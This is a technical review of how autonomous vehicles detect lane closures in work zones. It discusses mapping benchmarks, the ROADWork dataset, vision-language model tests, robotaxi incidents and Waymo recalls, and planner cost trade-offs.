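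| When the car acts | Changes caught, of 100 | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cue raises an alarm | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| Both of two independent cues do | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Either of two independent cues does | 99.8 | 1,988 | 5% |
| Both do, but the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 90 | 500 | 15% |

The last row is closer to a work zone, where one cause can affect several cues. If a crew leaves a ROAD WORK sign and a stack of cones on the shoulder after finishing, both suggest a closure that no longer exists. A truck ahead can hide both the cones and the arrow board, and low sun can wash out every orange object in the camera image. Successive images from one camera are also not independent, and two networks trained on the same recordings may fail on the same unusual layout.

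Lidar and cameras fail in different ways, so combining them helps, but the same truck can block both. A closure notice from the road authority or a report from a car that passed earlier doesn't depend on the car's own sensors. However, pooling reports from many cars can cause a map to miss temporary closures. Du and colleagues note that their system gradually votes out temporary results. This suits a permanent map but could erase a lane closure that lasts one night.

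Real detectors are also much weaker than the one in the example. If the best model from *Trust, but Verify* performed as well on stretches of road as on single frames, it would catch 72 of the 100 changes and raise about 26,000 false alarms. About one alarm in 360 would be real. A car that braked hard at each one would be a hazard, so it has to respond mildly to a weak alarm, such as by slowing a little and looking for more evidence. If it finds stronger evidence, it can then leave the lane.

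### Drawing the map while driving

Online mapping predicts the local map from live sensor data, so in principle the map is never out of date and the car doesn't have to compare a stored map with the road. A typical network takes images from cameras all around the car, converts them into an overhead view, and draws lane dividers, road edges and crossings as lines.

*Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja, Fu and colleagues, 2023) cast doubt on published scores that had made mapping roads from camera images look nearly solved. In nuScenes, a widely used dataset from Boston and Singapore, about 80 per cent or more of the validation and test samples lay within five metres of a training sample. In Argoverse 2, which covers six US cities, the share was over 40 per cent. A network could therefore score well by recognising a place and recalling its map. For example, one model drew a side road that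 was completely hidden in its camera images.

Lilja and colleagues re-split the data so that the training and test sets had no streets in common. The score of a leading model, MapTRv2, fell from 72.7 to 26.2 mAP on nuScenes and from 65.3 to 55.2 on Argoverse 2. In cities or districts it had not been trained on, it averaged 21.4 on nuScenes and 45.5 on Argoverse 2. The smaller fall on Argoverse 2 suggests that larger and more varied training data help a model map unfamiliar roads.

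Later researchers changed both their tests and their models. Zheng, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *MapLightning*, made the separated streets their default test, and a lightweight version of their model beat MapTRv2 by 10.1 points on nuScenes and 16.2 on Argoverse 2. Schwarzkopf and colleagues kept test scenes at least 50 metres from training scenes and withheld the test maps. They also asked models to predict a much fuller map, including signs and traffic lights. The four models they tested scored only 7 to 9 mAP, and around 2 for traffic signs.

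Other researchers have added stored information back in. *ReSMap* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combined cameras with satellite images and reached 54.9 mAP on nuScenes when the training and test streets were separate, compared with 40.3 for a leading camera-only model. *AerialFusionMapNet* (2026) used aerial images and reached 54.7 on separate streets and 84.4 on the original split, where training and test streets overlap. *ReSMap* acknowledges that a satellite image is less useful if the road has been rebuilt or repainted since it was taken. *SDTagNet* (2025), which uses text from navigation maps, reports that such maps generally tend to make models fit their training area more closely.

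Even a perfect score on the usual online-mapping tests would not mean that a model can detect lane closures. The models learn to draw lane dividers, road edges and crossings, all of which can stay the same when cones close a lane, so a map can show them all correctly and still omit the closure. Schwarzkopf and colleagues provide 130 scenes in which the road had changed since they mapped it, so researchers can test models on outdated maps.

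### The dispute over detailed maps

Waymo, Amazon's Zoox and the Chinese company Baidu map an area in detail before their robotaxis serve it. Tesla and the British company Wayve rely mainly on live perception and learned driving, and use a simpler navigation map to choose the route. Supporters of detailed maps say the maps give the car extra knowledge and a way to check what it perceives. Critics object to the cost of keeping the maps current and to the errors that outdated maps cause.

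The fairest test would be to drive both designs past the same closures and count how often each enters the closed road. Accident and incident reports are a poor substitute because the driver supervising a Tesla can correct a mistake before it becomes an incident, while a driverless Waymo has no one to do that.

The best direct evidence about maps from an operator is Waymo's 2020 account of how its cars respond when the sensor data doesn't match the map. The account doesn't include a success rate, and the 2026 entries show that the system as a whole could still fail at closures.

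Research gives firmer support for using stored maps. In experiments by Wild and colleagues, a model scored 39.4 mAP from cameras alone and 77.7 when it also had an older map. Du and colleagues combined maps from repeated drives and reached 57.6 mAP on straight roads by the third pass, while the best single-pass method scored 39.9. Their test used only 15 clips, six of them on straight roads. Both results show that an imperfect map still helps on the large part of the road that has not changed.

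Critics of detailed maps can point to the results where the road has changed. The same model from *ArgoTweak* that benefited so much from an old map scored 14.0 on the changed elements, and the network in *NavMapFusion* left out visible road because its map lacked it. A car without a detailed map cannot leave out road for that reason.

A planner without a stored map can still rely on what it learned about a place in training. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) studied planners that learn to drive end to end, including one with no map and no training in map drawing. They trained one copy of each planner on drives that included the test locations and another on drives elsewhere, then tested both on new scenes. The copies trained elsewhere scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower on a 100-point driving score, mostly because they left the road or came too close to other objects.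 A planner without cameras or lidar, which could not recognise a place, lost only 1.5 points.

The gap was concentrated where a training drive had passed the same spot. For one planner, it was 6.9 points at those places and 0.7 elsewhere. The gap hardly changed when Poh and colleagues removed the part of training that taught the planner to draw a map, so the planner had memorised locations without being trained to do so. When they removed Pittsburgh from the training data and tested on the original recordings, two planners lost about 11 points there. An earlier experiment by other researchers also removed Pittsburgh but tested on partly re-rendered scenes, and it found no such drop.

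None of this work tested changed roads, and a commercial network trained on far more driving may memorise less. But if a network has memorised where a lane used to run, it could still predict the lane there after a crew has moved it. An engineer can open an HD map and correct the lane, but a layout stored across a network's weights is much harder to find and may take retraining to correct.

### The check that a map provides

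Removing the HD map prevents some errors and exposes others, depending on whether the map or perception is wrong.

| Situation | Car with an HD map | Car without one |
|---|---|---|
| A crew has repainted the lanes, and perception reads the new lines correctly | The old layout may pull the car off the right path | The car follows the new lines |
| The road is unchanged, but perception mistakes a scar in the asphalt for a lane line | The mismatch with the map reveals a problem | No stored layout contradicts the mistake |
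| Cones close a lane, and perception recognises the closure | The car stays out if this evidence outweighs the map | The car stays out |
| Cones close a lane, and perception misses the closure | The map and the paint both indicate an open lane | The paint indicates an open lane |

The first two situations can produce the same alarm, because the car cannot tell from a mismatch alone whether the map or its perception is wrong. On most roads it should favor the map, since changes are rare. Once it detects a work zone, it should give the stored lanes much less weight until the zone ends.

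In the fourth situation, which resembles the one Waymo describes for some of its freeway entries, the lane is closed but its painted lines still match the map. The match appears to confirm that the car's perception is working, so checking against the map doesn't reveal the closure. Either kind of car will stay out of the lane only if it interprets the cones and signs correctly.

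## Recognising that cones and signs close a lane

To stay out of a coned-off lane, a self-driving car has to detect each cone, join the cones into a line, and work out which side of the line is closed. It can get the last step wrong even if it does the first two perfectly.

### From single cones to a closed side

Detection gives the software a position and a label for each object, but the software also needs a rule for which objects belong together. *SAGE* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a taper as at least four cones, drums or similar devices on one side of the car, lined up at an angle to its direction of travel.

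The slant of a merging taper also shows which side is closed. A line of cones that starts at the right edge of the road and moves left closes the lane on its right. After the taper, the cones run parallel to the lanes, so their direction no longer shows which side is closed.

Suppose a self-driving car is in the left lane of a freeway with two lanes in its direction. The right lane is closed, but a slow truck ahead has hidden the taper and the warning signs. The car detects six cones, 130 feet apart, on the dashed line between the lanes. It locates each to within a few inches and joins them into a straight line. That line doesn't show which lane is closed, because both lanes are bare asphalt and the cones would stand in the same places if the left lane were closed instead. If the software picks the wrong side, it may steer the car around the truck, between two cones and into the closed lane.

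An arrow board, a RIGHT LANE CLOSED sign, a parked work truck or the behaviour of other drivers would show whether the cones close the lane. Many of these cues appear well before the cones, so the software has to store what the car passed up to a mile earlier.

### What the ROADWork dataset measured

*ROADWork* (Ghosh, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), from Carnegie Mellon University, is the largest public collection of work-zone images. It covers about 5,000 work zones, mostly in 18 US cities, and has 4,375 half-minute videos, 9,650 images with detailed labels, and 129,017 images with the path the driver took. Work zones are rare in ordinary driving footage. The researchers searched nearly 45 million frames from one source and kept 5,078, or about one in 9,000.

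The researchers first tested general-purpose models, which had learned from huge collections of other images, and then fine-tuned models (trained them further) on ROADWork. They scored detection by average precision (AP), the same kind of 0-to-100 score used for online maps. The table gives the 2025 version's results, with the best general-purpose detector in the first two rows.

| Task | Before | After | What the researchers changed |
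|---|---|---|---|
| Outline 15 kinds of work-zone object | 4.2 AP | 39.0 AP | Fine-tuning, with labels copied across video frames |
| Outline signs, sorted by their graphics | 1.1 AP | 32.8 AP | The same |
| Read the words on signs | 56.0% | 59.6% | Cropping and enlarging each sign |
| Read the words on small, distant signs | 13.2% | 32.3% | The same |
| Predict the end of the path to within 0.5° | 43.7% | 53.6% | Adding knowledge of work-zone objects |
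| Predict the path to within 0.5° | 67.2% | 75.3% | The same |

Fine-tuning helped most with detection. False alarms and loose outlines lower AP, as do missed objects, so a score of 39.0 doesn't mean that the model missed 61 per cent of the objects. The same model scored 58.8 under a more lenient standard for outlines.

Sign reading improved because Ghosh and colleagues used a detector to find each sign and then ran their specialised text reader on an enlarged crop. They did not fine-tune the reader because they lacked the letter-by-letter labels needed to retrain it. Even with the enlarged crops, it misread about two-thirds of the words on small signs. Two general-purpose models did far worse on signs overall. GPT-4o read 11.9 per cent of the words correctly, and Gemini 2.5 Flash read 4.5 per cent.

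Both versions of the model learned to predict paths from ROADWork. The part that labels the scene had also learned from ROADWork in one version, but only from a dataset with no work-zone objects in the other. An error of 0.5° is about 0.9 metres sideways at a distance of 100 metres, enough to put a car on the wrong side of a cone. On sharply curved paths, the better version placed the end of the path within 0.5° only 38.4 per cent of the time. It sometimes predicted a path towards the vehicle in front, and it failed in heavily blocked work zones. In one sequence, it predicted a path into work-zone objects and corrected it only when the car was closer.

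Most of the images come from phones behind a windscreen. A robotaxi also has lidar, which measures a cone's position directly, and its developer trains the detector on its own recordings. The low scores before fine-tuning are therefore weak evidence of how well a Waymo detects cones, but they do show that general training on internet images doesn't teach a model this skill.

### Missing cones, night work and human signals

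A knocked-over cone can also break the grouping, because it may be too low and flat for the detector to recognise. Where cones stand 130 feet apart, losing one leaves a gap of 260 feet, or 2.7 seconds of driving at 65 mph. Software that joins only cones less than 200 feet apart would then produce two short lines with an apparent entrance between them. A longer limit closes the gap but may connect cones that belong to separate work zones.

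Cones can also remain after the work has ended, or stand beside the road without closing anything. Ghosh and colleagues labelled only about 80 per cent of their images as active work zones.

When a lane is shifted but the old paint remains, it is harder for the car to group the cones into a single boundary, because a continuous painted line is easier to trace than a row of separate cones crossing it at a shallow angle.

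At night, lidar still measures the shape of a cone because it supplies its own light. Cameras have to read the signs and arrow boards, often in the glare of headlights and work lamps. Liu and colleagues cite federal figures showing that more than half of the fatal work-zone crashes in the United States in 2024 happened at night, but they leave night-time and high-speed work zones to future research. ROADWork includes some night scenes, but its Pittsburgh set covering rain, fog, snow and darkness has only about 157 images.

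An arrow board shows most clearly which way to merge. It is one of the rarer objects in ROADWork, with fewer than 1,000 examples, and the general-purpose detectors mostly failed to find it. Once the software has found the board, it still has to read the direction. The lamps flash, so they may be dark in a single image, and the software needs several frames to tell a flashing board from one that is switched off.

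Signs vary much more than cones. The signs in the ROADWork dataset have 360 different texts and 62 kinds of graphic, and some address pedestrians or delivery drivers. One announces that a Burger King is closed during construction, which a program searching for the word "closed" could mistake for a road closure. Dirt and vandalism cause errors even at close range, and the text-reading software misread one sign as "Keep Bight". Handwritten signs are harder still, because their lettering and wording don't have to follow a standard.

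A flagger can change what the car should do even when the cones haven't moved. Ghosh and colleagues describe a worker holding a stop sign while an oncoming car passes. The software has to recognise the worker, read the sign and follow the scene over time. A model that predicts a path from one image can't follow the scene over time.

### Tests of vision-language models

Vision-language models might supply the missing interpretation, since their training data includes written descriptions of roadworks and they can explain what a sign means. Three groups used ROADWork to test whether this helps the models produce a usable path.

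Liao, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested six models in *Work Zones challenge VLM Trajectory Planning* and found that mainstream ones failed to produce a correct path in 68 per cent of cases. By scenario, the failure rate ranged from 70 per cent for GPT-4o to 82 per cent for SimLingo, a model built for driving. A path failed if it was on average more than 50 pixels from the human driver's path and ended more than 100 pixels away. A safe path can fail this test if it differs enough from the driver's. In the difficult scenes that the researchers studied more closely, only about 9 per cent of the paths hit anything.

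Those difficult scenes fell into eight patterns. In one, dense rows of cones or drums stood on the pavement beside the road, closing a footpath but leaving the traffic lane open. In another, the models overreacted to signs. In both, the devices were clearly visible, but the models failed to identify what they closed.

Stronger models have done better but are still unreliable. *WorkDrive* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 17 per cent of GPT-5.2's paths and 22 per cent of Gemini 3 Pro's ran into obstacles. Newer models may do better. An untrained Qwen model with 32 billion parameters collided slightly more often than one with 8 billion, so size alone did not help. Jiang and colleagues argue that such models detect the cones but base their reasoning on familiar things such as traffic lights and pedestrians.

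That explanation is plausible, but part of the error arose because the models had to write their paths as pixel coordinates, which general-purpose models rarely do. When the researchers trained the smaller Qwen model on recorded paths, its error over the first five points fell from 3.6 pixels to 0.7. Those points lie just ahead of the car, where cones seldom change the path, so much of the improvement probably came from learning the format.

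The same training cut the model's collision rate from 19 to 15 per cent. The researchers then trained it to give a reason and a steering direction before the path, which lowered the rate to 11.5 per cent. A final round rewarded the model when its stated direction matched its path, and the rate fell to 7 per cent. That reward did not depend on whether the direction was right, so the last improvement probably came from better use of what the model had already learned about work zones.

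Liu and colleagues came closest to testing the third task on its own. They trained a model to identify which side of the road the work occupied before drawing a path. Human descriptions gave a side in 1,474 of the test scenes. When the model chose a side in these scenes, it matched the description 92.7 per cent of the time, and it chose the opposite side in 5.2 per cent of all 1,474. These figures imply that it was right in about 66 per cent of the scenes and output "none or both" in the remaining 29 per cent. The researchers regard "none or both" as cautious because it only switches off one safety check, but a missing warning can be as bad as a wrong one when a car is about to change lanes.

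A correct answer did not guarantee a correct path. When the researchers used the model's own paths directly, 2.25 per cent ended on the side that the human description had named as occupied. This figure excludes scenes in which the human driver also ended on that side, which happened 12.1 per cent of the time. In some of those, for instance, the driver had passed the work and returned to the lane. The software therefore also has to recognise when it no longer needs to keep left of the cones.

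Liu and colleagues gave their model a single image, and Jiang and colleagues gave theirs three images covering 0.8 seconds, so on a freeway neither model could use a sign the car had passed half a mile earlier. The models are also slow. The one in *SAGE* took 0.71 seconds to output the side and its decision, in which time a car at 65 mph travels about 68 feet. It took about three seconds to finish the path.

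### Wet concrete in San Francisco, a pit in Chongqing

Two accidents on city streets show how hard it is to tell from outside which task failed. On August 15, 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, entered a construction site on Golden Gate Avenue in San Francisco with no passengers on board. After a short distance, its front wheels sank into wet concrete and it got stuck (Mihalascu, 2023, *Cruise AV Robotaxi Gets Stuck In Wet Concrete In San Francisco*).

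The site was apparently marked. Business Insider's *A driverless car in San Francisco drove right into wet concrete* (2023) describes construction cones and workers with flags at each end of the block. Both this article and Gizmodo's *Self-Driving Car in San Francisco Gets Stuck in Wet Concrete* credit the news site SFGate with the first report, so they do not independently confirm each other. Neither establishes exactly where the cones and workers were when the car drove in.

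Cruise confirmed that the car had driven into a construction area, but the public record doesn't show whether it had detected the cones. It may have missed them, or detected them as separate obstacles and driven through a gap. A resident told reporters that the car mistook the concrete for a road. This is a guess, but a plausible one, because fresh concrete is flat and grey, and lidar may measure it as an ordinary surface. Cones and flaggers are there to warn drivers of hazards like this, so the car most likely detected them but misinterpreted them.

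On August 6, 2025, a robotaxi from Baidu's Apollo Go service fell into a construction pit in Chongqing with a passenger on board. Residents lowered a ladder and she climbed out unhurt, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi falls into construction pit in China, raising safety concerns* (2025), which relies on local media. The Standard's *Baidu self driving taxi falls into 3m pit in Chongqing* reports that the pit was three metres deep.

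Witnesses told reporters that barricades and warning signs surrounded the pit, and *Baidu’s Apollo Go robotaxi falls into construction pit in China* (2025) reports that a local shop owner told Huashang Newspaper the same. The hazard was probably marked. The Standard reports that it was unclear whether the car struck the barrier before it fell. If it did, the software either failed to detect a solid object or misjudged it. If the car drove through an opening, the software may have detected the barricades without treating them as the edge of a closed area.

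Unlike with the concrete, the car did not need to understand any signs to avoid the pit. A lidar or a pair of cameras can measure missing ground, although from a distance the near edge hides much of the hole. The Chongqing car therefore failed to respond to the hole itself as well as to any markings in its way. Baidu said that safety was its top priority, but the news reports give no technical cause.

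Waymo's recall filing is more informative than either record, since it states that the cars in Phoenix did not recognise the ramp-closure signs.

### Would more data solve it?

The case for more data is that a few thousand labelled images have already raised detection from 4.2 to 39.0 AP. A detector that Ghosh and colleagues trained on US images also worked in other countries. It found 558 work-zone images in a worldwide collection, including scenes in Europe and Asia, and 77 per cent of the images it picked out were correct. A general-purpose detector found 125, with 43 per cent correct. A robotaxi company records far more driving than a university can, so it could gather many more examples.

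However, work-zone layouts combine in too many ways for anyone to collect them all. Suppose ten features describe a layout, such as the type of device, the spacing, the lane affected and the lighting, and each can take four values. That gives 4^10, or about 1.05 million, combinations. ROADWork's 5,000 work zones could cover less than half a per cent of them, even if no two were alike. Real collections also repeat common layouts and miss rare ones. Differences between cities already affect detection, as Ghosh and colleagues found a gap of 7.4 AP when a detector moved from one city to another, even with a leading method for adapting it.

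A model doesn't need to encounter every combination if it learns the rules that produce them. The slant of a taper shows which side is closed whether the crew uses cones or drums, by day or by night. In the example, the model would have to learn the meanings of 40 feature values instead of a million combinations. *SAGE* applies this idea by training its model to state the lane's status and the occupied side in terms based on the US traffic-control manual. But the features interact. A flagger can overrule a sign, and a line of cones means something different on the shoulder, so the model still has to learn some combinations individually.

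High scores on familiar kinds of scene can't show whether a model has learned such rules. Jiang and colleagues, for example, used different video clips for training and testing, but both sets included every city. A stricter test would be to train a model on cones closing right lanes and drums closing left lanes, then test it on cones closing a left lane. If the model had learned the rule, it should do about as well as on the layouts in its training data.

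Liao and colleagues ran a similar test. They built a system that stores fixes for past failures and retrieves the nearest match, then tested it on an eighth failure pattern while giving it fixes only for other patterns. With fixes for one other pattern, its paths ended an average of 703 pixels from the human driver's. With fixes for all seven, the error fell to 275 pixels. Covering more patterns helped, but a larger store is also more likely to contain a close match, so the error could fall without the system learning any rule. When the system also had fixes for the eighth pattern, the error was 127 pixels.

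## Choosing a path when hazards compete

A car can recognise a closed lane and still drive into it if its planner rates every other path as worse. In the version of its recall report that NHTSA dates July 2, Waymo said the May 18 entries may have happened because its cars were "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". Waymo has not published its planner's priorities, but a simple model of planning shows how this can happen.

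### How a planner compares paths

Many planners generate a set of candidate paths, score each one and choose the best. PDM-Closed, a planner with hand-written rules, won a competition based on nuPlan, a large collection of recorded drives. Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) explain in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* that PDM-Closed starts from the centre line of a lane, combines several sideways offsets with several speed profiles, and scores the resulting paths. In one of their experiments, it did this ten times a second.

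The cost function adds up things the developer wants the car to avoid, such as hard braking, slow progress or a small gap to another vehicle. Their weights determine how much of one the car will accept to avoid another. Some faults can instead rule out a path completely. nuPlan combines both methods when it scores a planner after a drive. The score averages comfort, progress, speeding and safety margins, but drops to zero if the car causes a collision.

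It is hard to decide whether a planner should ban crossing a line of cones or only penalize it. If the planner bans it, the car cannot cross the cones to avoid a crash, and a wrongly detected line can stop the car on an open road. *WZPlanner* describes an older grouping method that could join cones on opposite sides of the road into one boundary, so that an open corridor looked blocked. If the planner only penalizes crossing, the car may cross the cones to avoid a larger penalty elsewhere.

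The planner's penalty for crossing cones also depends on how the software labels them. The most common labelling mistake by an early version of the model in *WZPlanner* was to label the edge of a work zone as an ordinary lane boundary. A planner that received that label might treat crossing the cones as a normal lane change.

A planner can also fail to look far enough ahead. PDM-Closed tests its speed profiles over only two seconds, and in two simulated scenes where a pedestrian stepped into the road, a collision was already unavoidable by the time the pedestrian came within that two-second window. At 65 mph, a car travels about 190 feet in two seconds, less than a quarter of the 780-foot taper described earlier. A planner with that limit would not account for a work crew parked further along an otherwise empty lane.

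### One penalty and two kinds of mistake

Suppose a self-driving car is behind a hazard on a freeway, such as a truck swaying in its lane, and a line of cones separates the car from an empty lane. All the costs in this example are invented. Staying in lane behind the hazard costs 10. The cost of crossing the cones is

probability that the lane is closed × penalty for entering a closed lane

The software has detected the cones but estimates only a 0.3 probability that the lane is closed. If the penalty for entering a closed lane is 20, the expected penalty for crossing is 0.3 × 20 = 6, and the car enters the closed lane. If the developer raises the penalty to 50, the expected penalty rises to 15 and the car stays where it is.

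The same car later reaches a lane shift, where it should follow the cones across the old painted line. The software wrongly estimates a 0.25 probability that the new lane is closed. For simplicity, staying behind the hazard again has a penalty of 10.

| Situation | Probability of closure | Cost of crossing, penalty 20 | Cost of crossing, penalty 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lane is closed | 0.3 | 6: the car enters wrongly | 15: the car stays out |
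| The lane has shifted and is open | 0.25 | 5: the car follows the shift | 12.5: the car wrongly refuses to follow it |

The higher penalty prevents an intrusion but causes a stall, which can also be dangerous because drivers behind may not expect a car to stop at the start of an open lane.

A penalty between 33.3 and 40 would give the right answer in both cases, but only because the software assigned the real closure a higher probability than the lane shift. Suppose it assigned a closure probability of 0.2 to another lane that was closed and 0.4 to another that was open. No single penalty would work for both, because it would have to exceed 50 to keep the car out of the closed lane and be below 25 to let it into the open one.

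Better recognition helps with both mistakes. If the software gave the closed lane a probability of 0.9 and the shifted lane 0.02, a penalty of 50 would give expected penalties of 45 and 1, and the car would choose correctly each time. A system can also respond to uncertainty in its estimate, for example by slowing down before it has to choose.

The car can still cross into the closed lane if the software overestimates the danger of staying behind the truck. If it scores staying at 20, the closed lane has the lower score, 15, even with the higher penalty, so the car crosses. A car that is certain the lane is closed would cross once the score for staying exceeded 50, as it might if the planner expected a collision. Crossing could be right if the car really is about to collide and the closed lane is empty. If the software has misjudged the truck's movement, it sends the car towards a work crew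 for no reason.

Waymo's phrase could therefore mean that the penalty was too low or that the hazard cost was too high. The June remedy addressed both recognition and priority, but Rivers counts eleven more closed-lane incidents after it. In the worked example, even with a higher probability and a higher penalty, the car could still cross if it overestimated the hazard enough.

Frequent replanning can make a borderline choice unstable. If the estimated probability fluctuates around the break-even point from one image to the next, a single low reading may start the lane change. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) notes that most work-zone detectors evaluate single images and do not track whether the car is approaching, entering, passing through or leaving the zone. The right path depends partly on this stage. Once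 the car is on the wrong side of the cones, a planner that penalizes every crossing may keep it there, because returning to the open lane means crossing them again.

### An earlier recall that names the conflict

Waymo described a similar conflict more precisely in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Some of its cars stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights, then drove on before the lights were off or the stop arm had folded back. Waymo had designed the cars to avoid impeding priority vehicles, including school buses. When the software classified a waiting car as impeding the bus, the car drove on.

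The software already had features for making way for buses, but the fault appeared only with a release dated August 20, 2025, in which Waymo changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. The new predictions caused the software to register, during these stops, that the car was blocking a priority vehicle. Waymo reports no change to the priorities themselves, so an order of priorities that had seemed safe became unsafe after a change elsewhere in the system.

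Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the behaviour and no collisions. Between November 5 and 17, it updated all 3,067 affected systems so that waiting for the bus took priority over making way. The freeway entries may have had a different cause, but in the school-bus cases Waymo's cars began to respond correctly before another goal overrode that response.

### What learned planners miss in human driving

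A planner that learns from recordings may not contain a penalty that an engineer can raise. It learns how to balance hazards during training, and that balance is spread across the whole network, so developers have to change the training examples or the reward to adjust it.

Relevant examples are scarce even for a company with a large fleet. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6.39 million miles of Waymo's driving logs to build *WOD-E2E*, a public dataset of difficult situations. Their automatic filters kept 6,888 miles, and human reviewers accepted about 30 per cent of that, or roughly 2,100 miles. Those miles are divided among eleven categories, only one of which is construction.

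Recordings also show what a driver did but not why. A driver who follows a van to the left shortly before the right lane closes may be responding to an arrow board, the cones or the van. A network that learns to follow the vehicle ahead will match most such recordings, but will be wrong when that vehicle is a work truck turning into the closed lane. The path model that Ghosh and colleagues trained on work zones sometimes aimed at the vehicle in front.

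Jiang and colleagues tried to add the missing reasons to the ROADWork recordings. A language model classified the driver's decision into one of 28 categories, identified likely causes and combined them into a short explanation. The researchers withheld later images while the model looked for causes, so that it could not infer them from the outcome. However, they also gave it a list of objects sorted by whether each lay on the path the driver later took, which revealed part of the outcome.

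An automatic grader kept only explanations that scored at least eight out of ten. Its decisions about which explanations to keep matched a human annotator's in 92 of 100 sampled cases. This suggests that the explanations are plausible accounts of the scene, but they may not be the drivers' actual reasons, because nobody asked the drivers.

Roadworks also create exceptions to the rules a network learns from ordinary driving. In most recordings, drivers do not cross solid lines, so a network should learn not to cross them either. It then needs enough examples of lane shifts to learn when crossing is allowed, without starting to ignore solid lines elsewhere.

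Hand-written rules have the same difficulty. The driving software in *WZPlanner* pulls the car's path towards the middle of the lane, but stops doing this within 25 metres of a detected work zone. At 65 mph, a car covers that distance in less than 0.9 seconds. If the software doesn't detect the work zone, it keeps pulling the path towards the middle of the lane.

### Planning tests with the cones supplied

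Hallgarten and colleagues built a test called interPlan to see whether planners could handle situations that are rare in ordinary recordings. They took real scenes from nuPlan and added objects or changed the destination, producing 80 simulated scenarios, ten of each of eight types. In one type, traffic cones and a construction zone block the car's lane. The test is "closed-loop", meaning that the simulated car follows its planned path and deals with the consequences.

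The simulator gives the planner the positions of the surrounding objects, so a failure cannot come from a camera missing a cone. In the hybrid planners, a language model chooses a manoeuvre, such as merging left or stopping, once a second. PDM-Closed works out the path. All scores in the table run from 0 to 100.

| Planner | Ordinary scenes | interPlan overall | interPlan construction zones |
|---|---|---|---|
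| PDM-Closed, hand-written rules | 92 | 42 | 18 |
| IDM+MOBIL, hand-written rules with lane changes | 75 | 31 | 21 |
| DTPP, learned costs for sampled paths | 73 | 25 | 18 |
| GameFormer, learned | 75 | 11 | 0 |
| Hybrid with Llama-7B | not given | 53 | 27 |
| Hybrid with Llama-13B | not given | 48 | 36 |
| Hybrid with GPT-3.5 | not given | 40 | 52 |

PDM-Closed scored nearly perfectly on ordinary scenes even though it cannot change lanes. It could pass some obstacles by moving sideways within its lane, but this rarely got it past a construction zone. Learned planners that output a path directly did worst overall. DTPP, which chooses among sampled paths, was one of the best learned planners.

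With only ten construction scenarios, one success or failure moves a score by up to ten points, so the difference between 18 and 21 means little. Readers also can't tell from a low score which mistake a planner made, because a car scores zero whether it gets stuck in front of the cones or causes a collision.

The hybrid with GPT-3.5 did best at construction zones but worst of the three hybrids overall. The hybrids often got the car stuck by switching between overtaking and waiting, and they often chose a manoeuvre that contradicted the language model's own analysis of the scene. These language models are now several generations old, but researchers still use the test. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) adds 80 scenarios to it, built from ten starting scenes.

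*WZPlanner*, from September 2026, describes a larger closed-loop test devoted to work zones. The test has 76 layouts in the driving simulator CARLA, each run in clear weather, fog and storms, for a total of 228 routes. Here the planner has to find the cones itself from simulated camera images, with lidar added in one version. The paper compares four models on 211 of the routes.

Their own model, BF++, had the highest driving score, 64.4 out of 100, using camera and lidar. SimLingo, which Liao and colleagues also tested, scored 59.3. SimLingo succeeded on slightly more routes than BF++, 37.4 per cent compared with 34.3, but it collided 71 times and BF++ 47 times. TransFuser++, an older type of end-to-end model, succeeded on 1.5 per cent of routes.

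BF++ did much worse in towns it had not trained on. In its two simulated training towns, the camera version scored 0.715 for locating work-zone boundaries to within half a metre, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false boundaries. In four other towns, it scored 0.174, and its score for drawing the right path fell from 0.967 to 0.400. Adding lidar made almost no difference to these results.

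### Models that write out their reasoning

Some recent models write a description of the scene and a reason for their decision before drawing a path. *WOD-E2E* compares such models with others but does not report a separate score for construction.

The dataset has 4,021 segments, each 20 seconds long. A model receives images from eight cameras, the car's recent motion and an instruction to go left, right or straight on, and then plots the car's path for the next five seconds. For each segment, human experts rated three possible paths from 0 to 10. They deducted two points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. A model whose path stays close to one of the three receives that path's rating.

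Poutine, which reasons in words before choosing a path, scored 7.99, the highest among the models that Xu and colleagues describe in detail. The other two reasoning models scored 7.74 and 7.56. Three models that do not write out their reasoning scored 7.78, 7.72 and 7.54, so reasoning alone does not explain the differences in score. Poutine's developers used the test's scoring method as the reward in training, which probably explains part of its lead. The reasoning model that scored 7.56 was instead rewarded for staying close to the recorded path.

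Jiang and colleagues isolated the effect of reasoning more directly by adding it to the same model in steps. Training on written reasons reduced the average path error only slightly, from 12.1 to 11.9 pixels, but cut the share of paths that hit an obstacle from 14.7 to 12.3 per cent. This training seems to have helped mainly by preventing some of the worst paths.

Such a model's written explanation may still differ from the path it plans. After the researchers also trained the model to state a steering direction, that direction matched the path only 80 per cent of the time. In most of the mismatches, the model stated a turn but drew a straight path, or the reverse. Another round of training raised the match to 100 per cent. If a model lacks that kind of training, an investigator could find a sensible explanation for avoiding a closed lane alongside a path that enters it.

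### What open-loop scores and simulation cannot show

*WOD-E2E* and the tests on ROADWork are "open-loop", meaning that the model draws a path from a recorded moment but no car follows it. The next image is the same whatever path the model draws. If a path drifts half a metre towards the cones, the test can't show whether the model would correct the drift or make it worse. Xu and colleagues chose this design because realistic simulation of camera images was too expensive.

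A model can also do well on an open-loop test without understanding the scene. Xu and colleagues cite earlier findings that a planner could score well on nuScenes by extending the car's past motion, without using the cameras. Their own dataset may also give the model a hint about how to respond, because the people who chose the test frames looked for ones in which the recorded car had already begun to react, and the model receives the car's motion up to that point.

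The scoring rule is also too loose to show which side of a cone the car would pass. At 25 mph or more, a path keeps the full rating if it is within 1 metre sideways of the rated path after three seconds and 1.8 metres after five. The middle of a 12-foot lane is 1.83 metres from the lane line, so a model could draw a path that ends with the middle of the car almost exactly on a row of cones along that line and lose no points.

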